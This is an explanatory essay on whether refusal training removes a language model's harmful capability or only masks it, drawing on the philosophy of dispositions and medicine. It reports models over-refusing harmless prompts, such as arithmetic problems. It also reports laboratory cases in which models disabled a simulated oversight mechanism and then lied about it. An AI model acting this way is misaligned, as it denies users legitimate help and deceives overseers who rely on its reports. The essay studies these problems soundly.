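# Whether suppressing a model's harmful behaviour counts as removing the underlying capability

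## Refusal training and the question it raises

Refusal training teaches a language model to decline certain requests, such as a request for instructions to make a poison gas. AI companies use it widely, and commercial chatbots usually refuse such requests in everyday use. But a refusal doesn't show whether the model has lost the ability to write the instructions or still has it and has learned to answer differently when asked. Suppression stops a behaviour from appearing but leaves what produced it in the model, whereas removal eliminates the capability itself. Researchers disagree about how to tell whether a capability is gone. The dispute over refusal training is partly about what happens inside these models and partly about what counts as fixing them.

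### Weights, pretraining and later training

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It does this with a neural network, a very large set of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a strength, recorded as a number called a weight. The weights, also called parameters, hold what the model has learned. The model has no separate file of facts or list of rules that someone could open and edit.

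The weights get their values from training, and most of the training is pretraining. The developer feeds the model some text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual one, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual word more probable. The developer repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its makers published the training data along with the weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

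Predicting text well takes knowledge and skill. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a document that poses the problem 347 × 28 and begins a worked solution. To continue it correctly, a model needs to know how to do long multiplication. To continue the record of a chess game, it needs to know the rules of chess. The same applies to chemistry and biology, and a developer who wants a model that is good at science will find it hard to leave out the knowledge that could be used to hurt people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, notes that a model trained on virology papers may be better able to assist with harmful biology.

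Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents and is a rather poor assistant. Post-training turns it into a model that answers questions. Three post-training methods are relevant here. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers that the developer supplies for a set of requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's own answers, and training makes the kind they rate highly more likely. Preference optimisation uses a preferred and a rejected answer to each request, and training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. For one version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred answers from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a model with 0.6 billion.

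All three methods adjust the weights set during pretraining, but their effect on what the model had already learned is less clear. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, think of a pretrained model as able to simulate many characters, and of post-training as bringing out and refining one of them, the helpful assistant. They are unsure how complete this account is. If it is roughly right, much of what the assistant never displays is still in the model.

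### Refusal training step by step

Refusal training applies ordinary post-training methods to harmful requests paired with refusals. The developer collects the requests and writes the refusals, or has another model write them. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents is paired with "Sorry, I cannot help with that." The developer also needs harmless requests with helpful answers, because a model trained only on refusals would learn to refuse everything.

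Deciding which requests a model should refuse can be difficult. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, published in August 2025, discusses a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user may be planning a holiday show or building explosives. With GPT-5, OpenAI began training the model to be as helpful as safety constraints allow, instead of choosing between full help and refusal. Plain refusal is simpler and is enough to show how the training works.

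With the examples in hand, the developer defines a loss, a number that is high when the model's answers are far from the desired ones. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write it in this form:

$$L(\theta) = \alpha \sum_{(x_h,\,y_r)} \ell(x_h, y_r; \theta) + (1-\alpha) \sum_{(x_b,\,y_a)} \ell(x_b, y_a; \theta)$$

Here θ stands for the weights. The first sum runs over harmful requests x_h with their refusals y_r, the second over benign requests x_b with their helpful answers y_a. The coefficient α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the refusals count. For supervised fine-tuning, the loss on a single example is

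$$\ell(x, y; \theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where π_θ is the probability that the model gives to each token of the desired answer, given the request and the tokens before it. Suppose that the model at first gives the word "Sorry" a probability of 0.02 after the filing-cabinet request. That word adds about 3.9 to the loss. Once the probability has risen to 0.9, it adds about 0.1.

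For each batch of examples, the training software calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would lower the loss, then moves the weight a little in that direction. Over many batches, refusals become the likely response to the harmful requests in the collection and, if the training goes well, to others like them.

Both sums in the formula measure the model's replies to particular requests, and neither measures whether the model could still write the withheld answer under other conditions. An update that erased the knowledge would lower the loss, but so would one that left the knowledge intact and made the model refuse the request. The training objective does not determine which of these happens, so experiments are needed to find out.

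Refusal training is a small part of a model's training. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Bianchi and colleagues that refusals need make up only about 5 per cent of the fine-tuning examples for a model to respond safely to about 95 per cent of toxic prompts. Ettinger and colleagues' counts show that roughly 90,000 of the 2.27 million examples used in supervised fine-tuning of the smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model, or 4 per cent, came from safety collections. Compared with trillions of tokens of pretraining, this looks more like adding to the model than rewriting it, although the number of examples is a poor guide to how much the model changes internally.

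The effect on behaviour can still be large. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used several methods to train each of three base models, with 8 or 9 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests. They then tested the models on 420 harmful prompts, most of them disguised. The base version of Gemma 2, a Google model from 2024, gave harmful answers to 72 per cent of the prompts. This fell to 31 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and to zero after preference optimisation. But both kinds of training also made the model refuse more harmless prompts. Of 250 that resembled harmful ones, the base model refused 0.4 per cent, the fine-tuned version 36 per cent and the preference-optimised version 32 per cent. A version that had also learned from written reasoning about why a request was safe or harmful refused only 0.8 per cent of the harmless prompts, but still answered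 8 per cent of the harmful ones.

Refusal training is known to make models refuse too much. Xue and colleagues attribute this to the harmless wording in harmful requests ("can you help me", "create a video"), which the model also learns to refuse. In their most striking result, they took a version of Llama 3, a 2024 model, whose refusals someone had already removed, and trained it to refuse again. Although the training included about 22,000 generic harmless examples for balance, the model then refused 96 per cent of a set of school arithmetic problems. When they replaced the generic examples with 248 harmless rewrites of the harmful requests, the figure fell to 1 per cent, and protection against harmful requests weakened only slightly.

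A model that responds to a sum with an apology may still be able to add. Xue and colleagues counted refusals by looking for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so their count doesn't show whether the models could have answered. Their models are also small and now old. Developers have since become much better at preventing harmful responses without making models refuse benign requests. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Opus 5 kept a high rate of harmless responses to single harmful requests while refusing benign ones about as rarely as any recent model.

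### Two kinds of harmful behaviour

So far the harm has come from a user who wants help with something dangerous. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) describes attempts to use the company's models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons. Developers call this kind of harm misuse, and it requires both a person with a dangerous aim and a model capable of helping.

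A model can also misbehave through its own tendencies, without anyone wanting it to. This is usually called misalignment. The standard example is deception, meaning behaviour that systematically gives others false beliefs, including about what the system itself is doing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes laboratory cases in which models, told to reach a goal "at all costs", disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about having done so. In a milder case, a game-playing system explained its silence towards another player by claiming to be on the phone with its girlfriend. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than its other recent models, more often complying when the operator's standing instructions asked it to assert things it had judged false. That case falls between the two kinds of misbehaviour, because a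 person gave the instruction but whether the model complied depended on its own tendencies.

A developer might reasonably want a public chatbot to have no knowledge of how to make nerve agents, but hardly anyone would want a model that could not produce a false statement, because it could not write a villain's lines or play a game that involves bluffing. A fix for deception therefore targets the model's propensity, how inclined it is to deceive in a given situation, more than its capability. The tools for the two problems overlap, however. Reinforcement learning from human feedback can teach a model to refuse and to be honest, but it can also produce flattery and deception if developers push too hard for human approval.

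### One model, four interventions

A fictional case helps keep the question about misuse separate from the details of any real product. Suppose a developer pretrains a model on a very large collection of text, including patents, textbooks and papers on toxic compounds. The model learns enough from these to write accurate instructions for a chemical weapon. The developer discovers this in tests before release and tries four remedies separately.

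- An output filter. The developer leaves the model as it is and adds a second program, which reads each answer before the user sees it and replaces a dangerous one with a stock reply.
- Refusal training. The developer trains the model further on harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers, as above.
- Unlearning. The developer trains the model further with a method meant to make it lose the dangerous chemistry in particular; such methods differ a good deal in what they do to the weights.
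- Retraining on filtered data. The developer takes the dangerous documents out of the collection and trains a new model from the beginning.

Each has real counterparts. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes small AI systems that screen for dangerous biology requests and outputs and divert the request to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks. When Anthropic found that it was blocking too many innocent questions, it retrained the screening system and cut diversions by about 85 per cent. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) classes such filters as external to the model because they leave its weights unchanged, and so remove nothing it has learned.

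Yoon and colleagues also point out that it is hard to specify what the developer wants removed. A rule against help with bomb-making could cover only step-by-step instructions, or it could also cover general chemistry that students and engineers need. We assume that the developer in the story drew this line sensibly and used the same line for all four remedies. We also assume that the data filtering worked perfectly, which it seldom does.

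Suppose a user asks each of the four systems, in ordinary words, how to make the weapon. All four reply, "I can't help with that." This is literally true of the retrained model but false of the model behind the output filter, which wrote the instructions before the filter discarded them. The reply alone doesn't show whether it is true of the refusal-trained and unlearned models.

An evaluation based only on such replies will score all four systems the same. Safety scores often rest on replies. In December 2026, for instance, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* introduced an index that rates models on refusing harmful requests while answering harmless ones. The index also tests whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques, which might well distinguish some of the four systems, but it still scores replies.

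The differences matter most when the model moves to a new setting. If the developer releases the chemistry model as an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and change, the output filter stays on the developer's servers. The effect of refusal training is kept in the weights, but people who download them can undo it with further training. The retrained model has no knowledge of dangerous chemistry to recover, so somebody would have to teach it.

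Which of the four interventions fixed the model depends on which of two standards from the philosophy of medicine we apply. People in that field have long argued over whether a treatment must act on the disease itself or need only spare the patient its effects.

Under the causal-basis standard, an intervention is a real fix if it changes the internal state that constitutes the problem and causes its symptoms. Retraining on filtered data meets this standard, but the output filter does not. We can't judge refusal training or unlearning until we know what they changed inside the model.

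Under the harm-based standard, an intervention is a genuine fix if the problem harms fewer people than it would have without the intervention. Any of the four interventions can meet this standard, including the output filter.

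## When a model has a capability it does not show

Whether refusal training meets the causal-basis standard depends partly on whether the model still has the capability afterwards. A capability is what a model could do under suitable conditions, even if it never does it. A small change of wording is surely a suitable condition, but it is less clear whether an elaborate prompt or an afternoon of further training is. Philosophers have debated the same problem for decades in simpler things, such as glasses and electrical wires, and some recent papers apply their work to AI.

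### Capabilities as dispositions

A wine glass in a cupboard is fragile even if nothing ever happens to it, because it would probably break if someone struck it. Philosophers call a property of this kind, which concerns what a thing would do in certain conditions, a disposition. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, argue that the capabilities and propensities of AI systems are dispositions too. They write both in the same way:

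$$p(v \mid \pi, \theta)$$

Here v is the behaviour of interest, such as a correct answer to a sum, and π stands for the properties of the context that affect it, such as how many digits the numbers have. θ stands for the properties of the system that interact with the context. In the formula for refusal training, θ meant the weights, but here it covers anything about the system that affects the behaviour, and a tester has to infer it. The vertical bar means "given", so the expression is the probability that a system with properties θ shows behaviour v in context π. To measure a disposition, a tester keeps the system fixed, varies π and records how the probability changes.

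The result is a curve, which holds more information than a single score. A model might add two-digit numbers correctly 99 per cent of the time, eight-digit numbers 80 per cent and twenty-digit numbers 10 per cent. Its average on an even mixture would be 63 per cent, but a model with quite different weaknesses could have the same average. Voudouris and colleagues compare such averages to dipping some tubes of unknown liquid, a piece of chocolate and two people's hands into a cup of tea, then concluding that the tea has a temperature of 62.5 per cent because five of the eight reacted.

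Capabilities and propensities are both dispositions, but a capability varies with task demands and a propensity varies with incentives. Task demands are features of a situation that make the behaviour harder or easier to carry out. For a cyberattack, these might include how many separate weaknesses the attacker has to link together. Incentives are features that make the system more or less inclined to attempt the behaviour, such as whether the user offers a moral justification or seems vulnerable, and whether there are signs that someone is monitoring the conversation.

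Voudouris and colleagues adopt three commitments from earlier work on dispositions. The first is that a disposition has a causal basis, meaning that something about the system and something about the context together cause the behaviour. For a glass, these are its material and the force of the blow, and for a model, they are its parameters and architecture and the problem. Testers need evidence that this causal relationship exists, but they don't need to know its internal workings. The second commitment is gradedness, meaning that a system can have more or less of a disposition. The third is comparability, meaning that one system can have more of a disposition than another even if nobody has tested the two in identical contexts.

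A model can have a capability it never shows because the capability has a causal basis. If a capability were only a pattern in a model's outputs, a model that always refused would lack it by definition. On the dispositional account, refusal training changes θ, but it remains open whether it changes what the model needs to meet the demands of chemistry or only how it reacts to incentives.

Varying the difficulty of the questions will not show whether a model that refuses to answer has the capability. Suppose a tester asks the refusal-trained chemistry model harder and harder questions about making weapons, and it declines them all. It scores zero at every level of difficulty, as would a model that knew no chemistry and also declined. Voudouris and colleagues point out that a system might be able to produce a harmful synthesis route yet never do so in any ethically permissible test. They suggest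 testing it on harmless tasks with the same structure and extrapolating, much as engineers estimate the strength of a material without pulling it apart. But this requires knowing which harmless tasks share the relevant structure, and they admit that no mature theory yet explains what makes a problem hard for a language model.

### What it means for a model to try

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability if, roughly, it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Similarly, a swimmer who stays on the beach can still swim, because she would succeed if she tried. More precisely, a model is able to do a task if and only if, under some set of background conditions, the following holds reliably across test questions: if the best explanation of the model's output is that it is directed at the task, then the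 model succeeds.

On this account, the model is its parameters and architecture. The background conditions are everything around it that a tester can vary, including the prompt's wording, the method of picking words from the model's probabilities, and any surrounding software.

"Trying" is only shorthand here, and Harding and Sharadin do not assume that language models have intentions. They offer a behavioural test with two parts. An output counts as directed at a task if:

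- it changes when the tester alters the input in ways that are relevant to the task; and
- it stays the same when the tester alters the input in ways that are irrelevant to the task.

Suppose a model answers 57 when a user asks for 23 + 34. If it is trying to add, its answer should change when the user replaces 23 with 24, and should stay the same when the user asks for "the sum of 23 and 34" instead. If the user first tells the model to output 57 whatever the question, the answer is still correct but no longer depends on the numbers, so the model is not trying to add. If the user asks for a random number between 50 and 60 and the model happens to give 57, the output also fails the test, because rewording the request may change the number.

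To evaluate a capability, a tester asks many questions under several sets of background conditions, discards the outputs that fail the test for trying, and checks how often the rest succeed. Reliable success under one set of conditions is enough to show the capability. This method treats refusals sensibly. The reply "I can't help with that" stays the same when the user asks about a different nerve agent, so it is not an attempt at the chemistry, and the tester discards it instead of counting it as a failure.

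Harding and Sharadin conclude that reinforcement learning from human feedback mostly leaves capabilities alone and makes models try less often to do harmful things. They argue that this training changes the parameters very little compared with earlier training, and that the usual algorithms penalise large departures from the original model's outputs. They add that further training easily undoes it and suitable prompts get round it. Prompts provide the most direct evidence under their definition, because prompting doesn't change the weights. If a prompt leads the refusal-trained model to attempt the recipe and it reliably succeeds, it has the capability.

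A model trained so well that it never tries is much harder to assess. Harding and Sharadin raise this hypothetical case themselves. Every output is a refusal, so the tester discards them all and has nothing left to judge. If the conditional "if it tries, it succeeds" counts as trivially true because the model never tries, then any model that always refuses has the capability, including one that never saw any dangerous chemistry. The conditional could instead be read as a claim about what would happen if the model did try, but Harding and Sharadin are unsure whether that claim has a definite truth value, given how thin their notion of trying is. They also think most of us would want to say that the training had removed the ability in this case.

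Philosophers met a similar problem with human abilities. Someone may be able to dance and yet flail whenever she tries, because trying makes her nervous. One solution is to say that a person can do something if some action is practically available to her and she would typically do that thing if she tried to perform the action. The nervous dancer might manage to dance by trying only to follow the music. Harding and Sharadin say they could amend their account this way. They would measure how available an action is to a language model by the probability that the model produces text that amounts to performing it.

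With the amendment, the perfect refuser does lose the capability, because every route to the recipe has become extremely improbable. The amendment has two drawbacks. First, the usual way of turning a model's scores into probabilities gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, so someone has to choose a cut-off. Second, the amendment treats the perfect refuser the same as the model that never learned the chemistry, even if a little further training would bring the recipes back only in the refuser. For models that try only in a very narrow range of cases, Harding and Sharadin suggest looking at internal states as well as behaviour.

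No test of ordinary length could show that a real model is a perfect refuser. The version of Gemma 2 that gave no harmful answers was tested on only a few hundred prompts, a very small sample of the background conditions someone might try.

### Masks and finks

Both accounts build on the idea that a disposition has something to do with what would happen under certain conditions. On the simplest version, called the simple conditional analysis, a thing is disposed to respond in a certain way to a stimulus if and only if it would respond that way if it received the stimulus. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, called this analysis "Simple indeed – but false" and credited C. B. Martin with refuting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) sets out the main counterexamples.

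A fragile glass packed in protective material survives if someone strikes the parcel. Most people would say that the glass is still fragile and that the packing interrupts the process by which the blow would break it. Philosophers call the packing a mask.

Another counterexample involves a live wire, which conducts electricity when a conductor touches it. Suppose a device attached to the wire senses when a conductor is about to touch it and instantly makes the wire dead. The wire is live as long as nothing touches it, but touching it would never produce a current. Philosophers call such a device a fink. A fink removes a disposition just when the disposition would have shown itself, whereas a mask leaves the disposition in place.

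Lewis repaired the analysis by asking what would happen if the object kept the relevant internal property for long enough. The wire would conduct if it kept its free electrons, so it counts as live. This change doesn't solve the problem of the packed glass, which keeps its molecular structure throughout and still doesn't break.

Harding and Sharadin consider an output filter that catches every harmful output. They conclude that the model keeps its general ability but lacks it in that deployment, because the filter masks it. Voudouris and colleagues make a similar point about a fragile glass in a protective box. They say testers should decide before measuring anything whether they are interested in the glass or in the glass and box together.

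Refusal training involves no separate box, because whatever stops the harmful answer is in the same weights as any chemistry knowledge that remains. It also isn't a fink, since answering a request does not normally change a model's weights. If refusal training hides a capability, it does so as a mask inside the model itself. Philosophers call this an intrinsic mask and disagree about whether one can exist.

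### Can a mask be part of the thing it masks?

Someone who thinks that refusal training removes the capability could argue as follows.

1. Whatever makes the model refuse is part of the model itself.
2. It is a lasting part, and it reliably prevents the harmful answer.
3. A thing with a lasting internal feature that reliably prevents a response is not disposed to give that response.
4. Capabilities follow the same rule as other dispositions.
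5. So the refusal-trained model no longer has the capability.

If a model's weights define it, it is hard to deny that refusal is part of the model. Models vary considerably in how reliably they refuse. Gemma 2 still answered many harmful prompts after supervised fine-tuning, so it clearly kept some of its capability, whether or not one regards refusal as a mask. The argument is more interesting for a model that almost never answers such prompts.

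The third premise is the one philosophers dispute. Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, defend it with examples. In one, a sorcerer enchants a glass so that, if anyone strikes it, an internal property will change its molecular structure before it can break. They find it plausible that this glass is not fragile. Another compares two people who drink milk. Joon's body doesn't make lactase, the enzyme that breaks down lactose, so Joon mixes some into the drink and avoids discomfort, but is still lactose intolerant. Jim's body does make lactase, and nobody would say that Jim is lactose intolerant too but has a built-in mask.

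Sungho Choi, another opponent of intrinsic masks, argues that allowing them has absurd consequences. Aluminium has the kind of microstructure that makes other metals rust, but it forms a protective layer of oxide. If that layer were an intrinsic mask, aluminium would be disposed to rust. By the same reasoning, a healthy bird would be disposed to fall out of the sky, and its ability to fly would mask that disposition.

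On the other side, Randolph Clarke recalls a childhood game of American football in which he had broken free of the defenders and was running for the goal when he dropped the ball. Clarke says he was able to score, but his own tendency to drop the ball got in the way. Ashwell (2010) argues that anyone who accepts finks and masks at all should accept intrinsic ones, as should anyone who thinks that standard dispositions such as fragility are intrinsic to the objects that have them. If Clarke and Ashwell are right, a model trained to refuse can still have the capability while an internal mask stops it from showing, and the training counts as suppression. On Choi's view, a model that refuses reliably enough may have lost the capability, even if its weights still contain all the chemistry knowledge.

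Choi challenges defenders of intrinsic masks to explain how the football case differs from the aluminium case. Michael Fara's answer, which Handfield and Bird discuss, is that a temporary internal mask leaves the disposition in place, while a permanent one removes it. Someone who gets stomach-aches from lemons keeps that disposition after drinking a protective glass of milk, but loses it after an operation that improves their digestion. Applied to language models, this has the odd result that two identical copies could differ in their capabilities because of who owned them. Refusal is permanent for a company's customers, who can't change the weights, but the owner of a downloaded copy can remove it at any time.

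Kittle (2015), in *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks*, answers that a description such as "disposed to break when dropped" is incomplete until it specifies the circumstances. A metal rod may break when dropped at 10 to 20 kelvin, close to absolute zero, but survive the same fall at room temperature. Dispositions also differ in how often the response has to occur. An irascible man may get angry only half the times he is provoked, whereas something soluble should dissolve nearly every time. Kittle suggests that a thing can't have two opposed dispositions if both require the response nearly every time and the circumstances for one are the same as, or fall within, the circumstances for the other. This is why it sounds absurd to say that a healthy bird is disposed to fall in ordinary flying conditions, although it is disposed to fall in a vacuum. The young Clarke could have both of his dispositions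 because neither requires the response nearly every time.

By Kittle's standard, a model can be disposed both to refuse plain requests for the recipe and to write it when the request takes some other form. These dispositions conflict only if the disposition to refuse covers every circumstance in which the model might write the recipe, and hardly ever fails there. Kittle's approach therefore favours the view that most refusal-trained models keep the capability, but it doesn't support that view for a model that always refuses.

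Tugby (2016), in *On the Reality of Intrinsically Finkable Dispositions*, imagines a robot with enough charge to kill anyone who touches it. A built-in modulator disconnects the battery at the moment of contact, so the robot is safe. If someone detaches the modulator and changes nothing else, the robot becomes deadly, but it has gained nothing that could give it a new power. Tugby concludes that it was disposed to electrocute people all along. He proposes that an object has a disposition despite an internal interferer if it has a part that we would ordinarily think gives it the disposition, and if someone could physically remove the interferer without adding anything to the object. Aluminium does not meet these conditions, because a metal that formed no protective oxide would be a different substance. Tugby accepts that a flying bird is disposed to fall, since it has to work constantly to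 stay in the air.

Tugby's conditions are the most useful of these proposals for refusal training because researchers can check whether the network still has its knowledge of chemistry, and whether someone could remove the refusal without adding any. The answer depends on where refusal sits inside the network. But a network has a fixed set of weights, so removing something means changing their values, and a changed value is not obviously a loss or a gain. The closest equivalent to detaching the modulator would be a small change that stopped the refusals and contained no information about chemistry.

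The premise that capabilities follow the same rule as other dispositions deserves more scrutiny. In a footnote, Handfield and Bird observe that a person may be capable of smoking and have no disposition to smoke, but they think their argument applies to capacities anyway. Yet a non-smoker still has the capacity to smoke, even though their settled unwillingness is internal, may last a lifetime and reliably prevents smoking. If refusal resembles unwillingness, it removes a propensity and leaves the capability intact. A defender of the argument could reply that the non-smoker might one day decide to smoke, whereas a perfectly trained model will never write the recipe. This reply has some force for a model that always refuses, but very little for one that will comply when given the right prompt.

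The philosophical dispute is not settled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several critics of Choi's position, including Bird in an unpublished manuscript. Choi (2019) still described the debate as ongoing in *Reverse‐Cycle Intrinsic Finks*.

A part can have a disposition that the whole lacks, so the outcome matters less than one might expect. Handfield and Bird describe a pile of uranium large enough to melt down, with a fail-safe mechanism that drops rods into it when radiation rises. The pile, rods and working mechanism together are not disposed to melt down, but the uranium alone still is. Someone could likewise deny that the refusal-trained model is capable of writing the recipe, yet accept that some part of it holds the necessary chemistry. Handfield and Bird would want a principled reason for picking out that part. They discuss a pocket calculator whose processor can add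 any two numbers but whose display and memory stop at ten digits, and ask why the processor alone should determine what the calculator is disposed to do. The same question applies to a store of chemical knowledge that needs the rest of the network to produce a sentence.

### Does further training reveal an ability or create one?

If a model writes weapon recipes only after further training, the ability may belong to a different model. This complicates a common test of whether refusal training left a capability intact, which is to train the model a little more and see whether the harmful answers return. Voudouris and colleagues hold the system fixed and vary only its context, but further training changes the weights, and so changes θ. A curve measured after that training describes the new system. Harding and Sharadin likewise count a model before and after fine-tuning as two models. They see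 no difference in kind between fine-tuning a model and training a new one that starts from the old one's weights.

Saying that a model has any capability that training could bring out would be far too broad. With enough data and computing power, a large network can learn a great many things, so this definition would count even the model retrained on filtered data as capable of making the weapon. Tugby borrows an example from the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker. A knife-shaped piece of butter would cut wood if someone turned it into steel, but this gives it only a conditional power, the potential to gain an ability through some positive change.

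Applying the rule strictly can miss important differences between models. Suppose two models refuse every request about weapons. One starts writing accurate weapon recipes after further training on twenty examples that contain no chemistry, while the other first needs training on a large collection of chemistry texts. Before the training, neither has the capability in the strict sense, but a developer deciding which to release would want to know about the difference.

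Harding and Sharadin reply that further training can be evidence about the original model even though it produces a new one. If the further training needs very little computing power compared with the original training, the original model probably had the ability already. They suggest that the amount needed might measure how hard a capability is to elicit. That amount alone can mislead, though, because some things take little training to teach. A model might learn a new four-digit code from a handful of examples without having known it before. The content of the examples matters more. If they include no chemistry, and the model afterwards correctly answers questions about compounds that they never mentioned, it didn't learn those answers from the examples. Relearning tests, which measure how much further training brings a lost ability back, depend on this reasoning.

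Another reply is to look for the ability without any training. One way is steering, which adds a set of numbers to a model's internal activity while it runs, without changing its weights. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) distinguish latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which a model can acquire only through explicit training. They compared the internal activity of a small Qwen3 model before and after post-training, converted the difference to fit a larger base model, and added it to the larger model's activity while that model worked on mathematics problems. The larger model's accuracy on one test rose from 61.1 to 71.3 per cent, compared with 67.8 per cent for the version that had gone through ordinary post-training. The method worked better when the model had learned more of the relevant skill in pretraining.

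This suggests that post-training can greatly improve performance without creating the underlying skill. The result is weaker evidence about refusals, because nobody had trained these models to hold back their mathematics. The added numbers also came from another model, so they might have brought something new with them, but they amount to only one direction for each layer. That seems too little to hold much mathematics, though it may well be enough to change how a model uses what it knows. Steering is a borderline case for Harding and Sharadin too. It leaves the parameters unchanged, which suggests that the model is the same, but they allow that sufficiently complex additions around a model can turn it into a new one.

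A more radical reply is to treat capability as a matter of degree. Some philosophers define dispositions by proportions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Manley and Ryan Wasserman hold that a glass is disposed to break when struck if it would break in a suitable proportion of the possible cases in which it is struck, and that it is more disposed to break than a mug if its proportion is higher. Barbara Vetter drops the condition that the glass is struck and counts all the possible cases in which it breaks, which brings dispositions close to what a thing *can* do. Refusal training would then reduce a capability by making the harmful answer rarer across the possible cases, and whether it had removed the capability would depend on where we set the threshold. The weakness is that someone has to decide which cases to include and how much each should count. If we include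 cases in which someone retrains the model, the original difficulty returns.

Ability comes in degrees, even without an exact measure of it. One person is fluent in French but chooses not to speak it, another has forgotten the French they learned at school but could recover it in a few weeks, and a third has never studied it. The model behind the output filter is like the first person, and the model retrained on filtered data is like the third. A refusal-trained model falls somewhere between the first and the second, depending on how much effort it takes to get the answers out of it.

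The question can also be asked about a system other than the model alone. Voudouris and colleagues hold that no single choice of system is right for every purpose, but that testers should say which one they mean. Harding and Sharadin separate what a model can do from what a user can do with it. For an open-weight model, the relevant system might be the weights together with a person with some skill and a modest budget. Retraining is then something the system does, rather than a change that turns it into a different system. Voudouris and colleagues warn that results for people and AI together depend heavily on the people. A fair comparison of the refusal-trained model with the one retrained on filtered data would therefore give both to equally skilled users with the same budget.

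## Two standards of effective treatment in medicine

Many medical treatments leave the patient's underlying condition in place. A painkiller meets the harm-based standard because it eases the pain of a worn joint, and most patients would say it had worked even though the joint isn't repaired. Penicillin meets the causal-basis standard because it kills the bacteria that are making someone ill. Stegenga (2015), in *Effectiveness of Medical Interventions*, argues that a treatment can be effective by meeting either standard.

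### Stegenga's argument

Stegenga begins with what he calls a platitude, that an effective medical intervention improves health by curing a disease or at least treating its symptoms. Having an effect isn't enough, since coffee and baseball bats have effects on people too.

1. A medical intervention is effective if and only if it improves a person's health by targeting a disease.
2. A state is a disease if and only if it has a constitutive causal basis in the person and also harms them.
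3. An intervention that successfully acts on either the causal basis or the harm therefore goes at least some way towards making the state no longer a disease.
4. So an intervention that improves someone's health by acting on either one is effective.

Philosophers call this view of disease a hybrid account, because it combines a fact about the body with a judgement about what is bad for the person. On this account a disease requires both, so removing either one is enough to end it. Drouet, Ferry-Danini and Paternotte (2019), in *Compte rendu*, a review of Stegenga's later book *Medical Nihilism*, point out that a stricter definition of disease makes the test of treatment easier to pass, because each added condition is another that a treatment can remove.

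Taken literally, the reasoning implies that someone no longer has a disease if insulin controls their diabetes so well that it does them no harm, because one of the two ingredients has gone. Yet they would become dangerously ill if they stopped the injections, and most doctors would say that they still have diabetes. A defender could answer that depending on injections is itself a harm, or that step 3 requires only progress towards ending the disease. Stegenga does allow that effectiveness comes in degrees.

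### The constitution and the origin of a disease

The constitutive causal basis of a disease is the bodily state that makes up the disease and produces its symptoms. The disease's origin is whatever first caused that state, often something outside the body, such as a poison.

In type 1 diabetes, damage to the pancreas leaves it unable to produce insulin, the hormone that controls blood sugar. Blood sugar rises, which causes hunger, weight loss, fatigue and eventually death. This chain of events is well understood, but the cause of the damage to the pancreas is not. Frederick Banting and Charles Best still developed an excellent treatment around 1920 by purifying insulin from laboratory animals and injecting it into patients. A treatment can therefore meet the causal-basis standard without addressing the disease's origin. Conversely, removing the origin may come too late to help. If someone's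 liver has failed after years of exposure to a toxic solvent, ending the exposure is not enough to treat them.

The distinction is harder to draw for infections. Stegenga lists viruses among the distant, external causes of disease, but his standard example of treating a constitutive basis is an antibiotic, which attacks bacteria. The two claims are consistent if we count a microbe as a cause of the disease when it enters the body and as part of the disease's constitutive basis once it is multiplying there.

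### Rival views of disease

The whole argument depends on its definition of disease. Philosophers have proposed several other definitions, each with its own consequences for what makes a treatment effective.

| View | When a state is a disease | When an intervention is effective |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalism (Boorse) | Some part of the body works less efficiently than is typical | It returns that part to typical efficiency |
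| Normativism (Cooper) | The state is bad to have, unlucky and medically treatable | It reduces the harm that the state does |
| Hybrid account (Stegenga) | The state has a constitutive causal basis and does harm | It improves health by acting on the basis or the harm |
| Eliminativism (Ereshefsky) | Medicine can do without the category | It successfully targets the state in question, whatever we call it |

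Christopher Boorse, the best-known naturalist, defines disease without appeal to values. The normal function of a part of the body is its statistically typical contribution to survival and reproduction among members of the same species, sex and age group. A disease is an internal state that reduces some function below typical efficiency. On this view a drug that only dulls pain is not effective, because the faulty part works no better than before.

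Stegenga's main objection is that biology alone doesn't settle whom to compare a patient with. Someone with depression may have unusual brain function compared with the whole population, but ordinary function compared with people who have suffered similar losses. Whether they have a disease then depends on the choice of group. He adds that if he hurt his head in a drunken bar fight, the injury might be normal among people who get into such fights, but he would still be hurt. Being unusual is also not enough to make a trait a disease. A man who is five feet tall may have trouble finding a partner, but his height isn't a disease. We have to judge which abnormalities are bad for people before we can say which ones are diseases.

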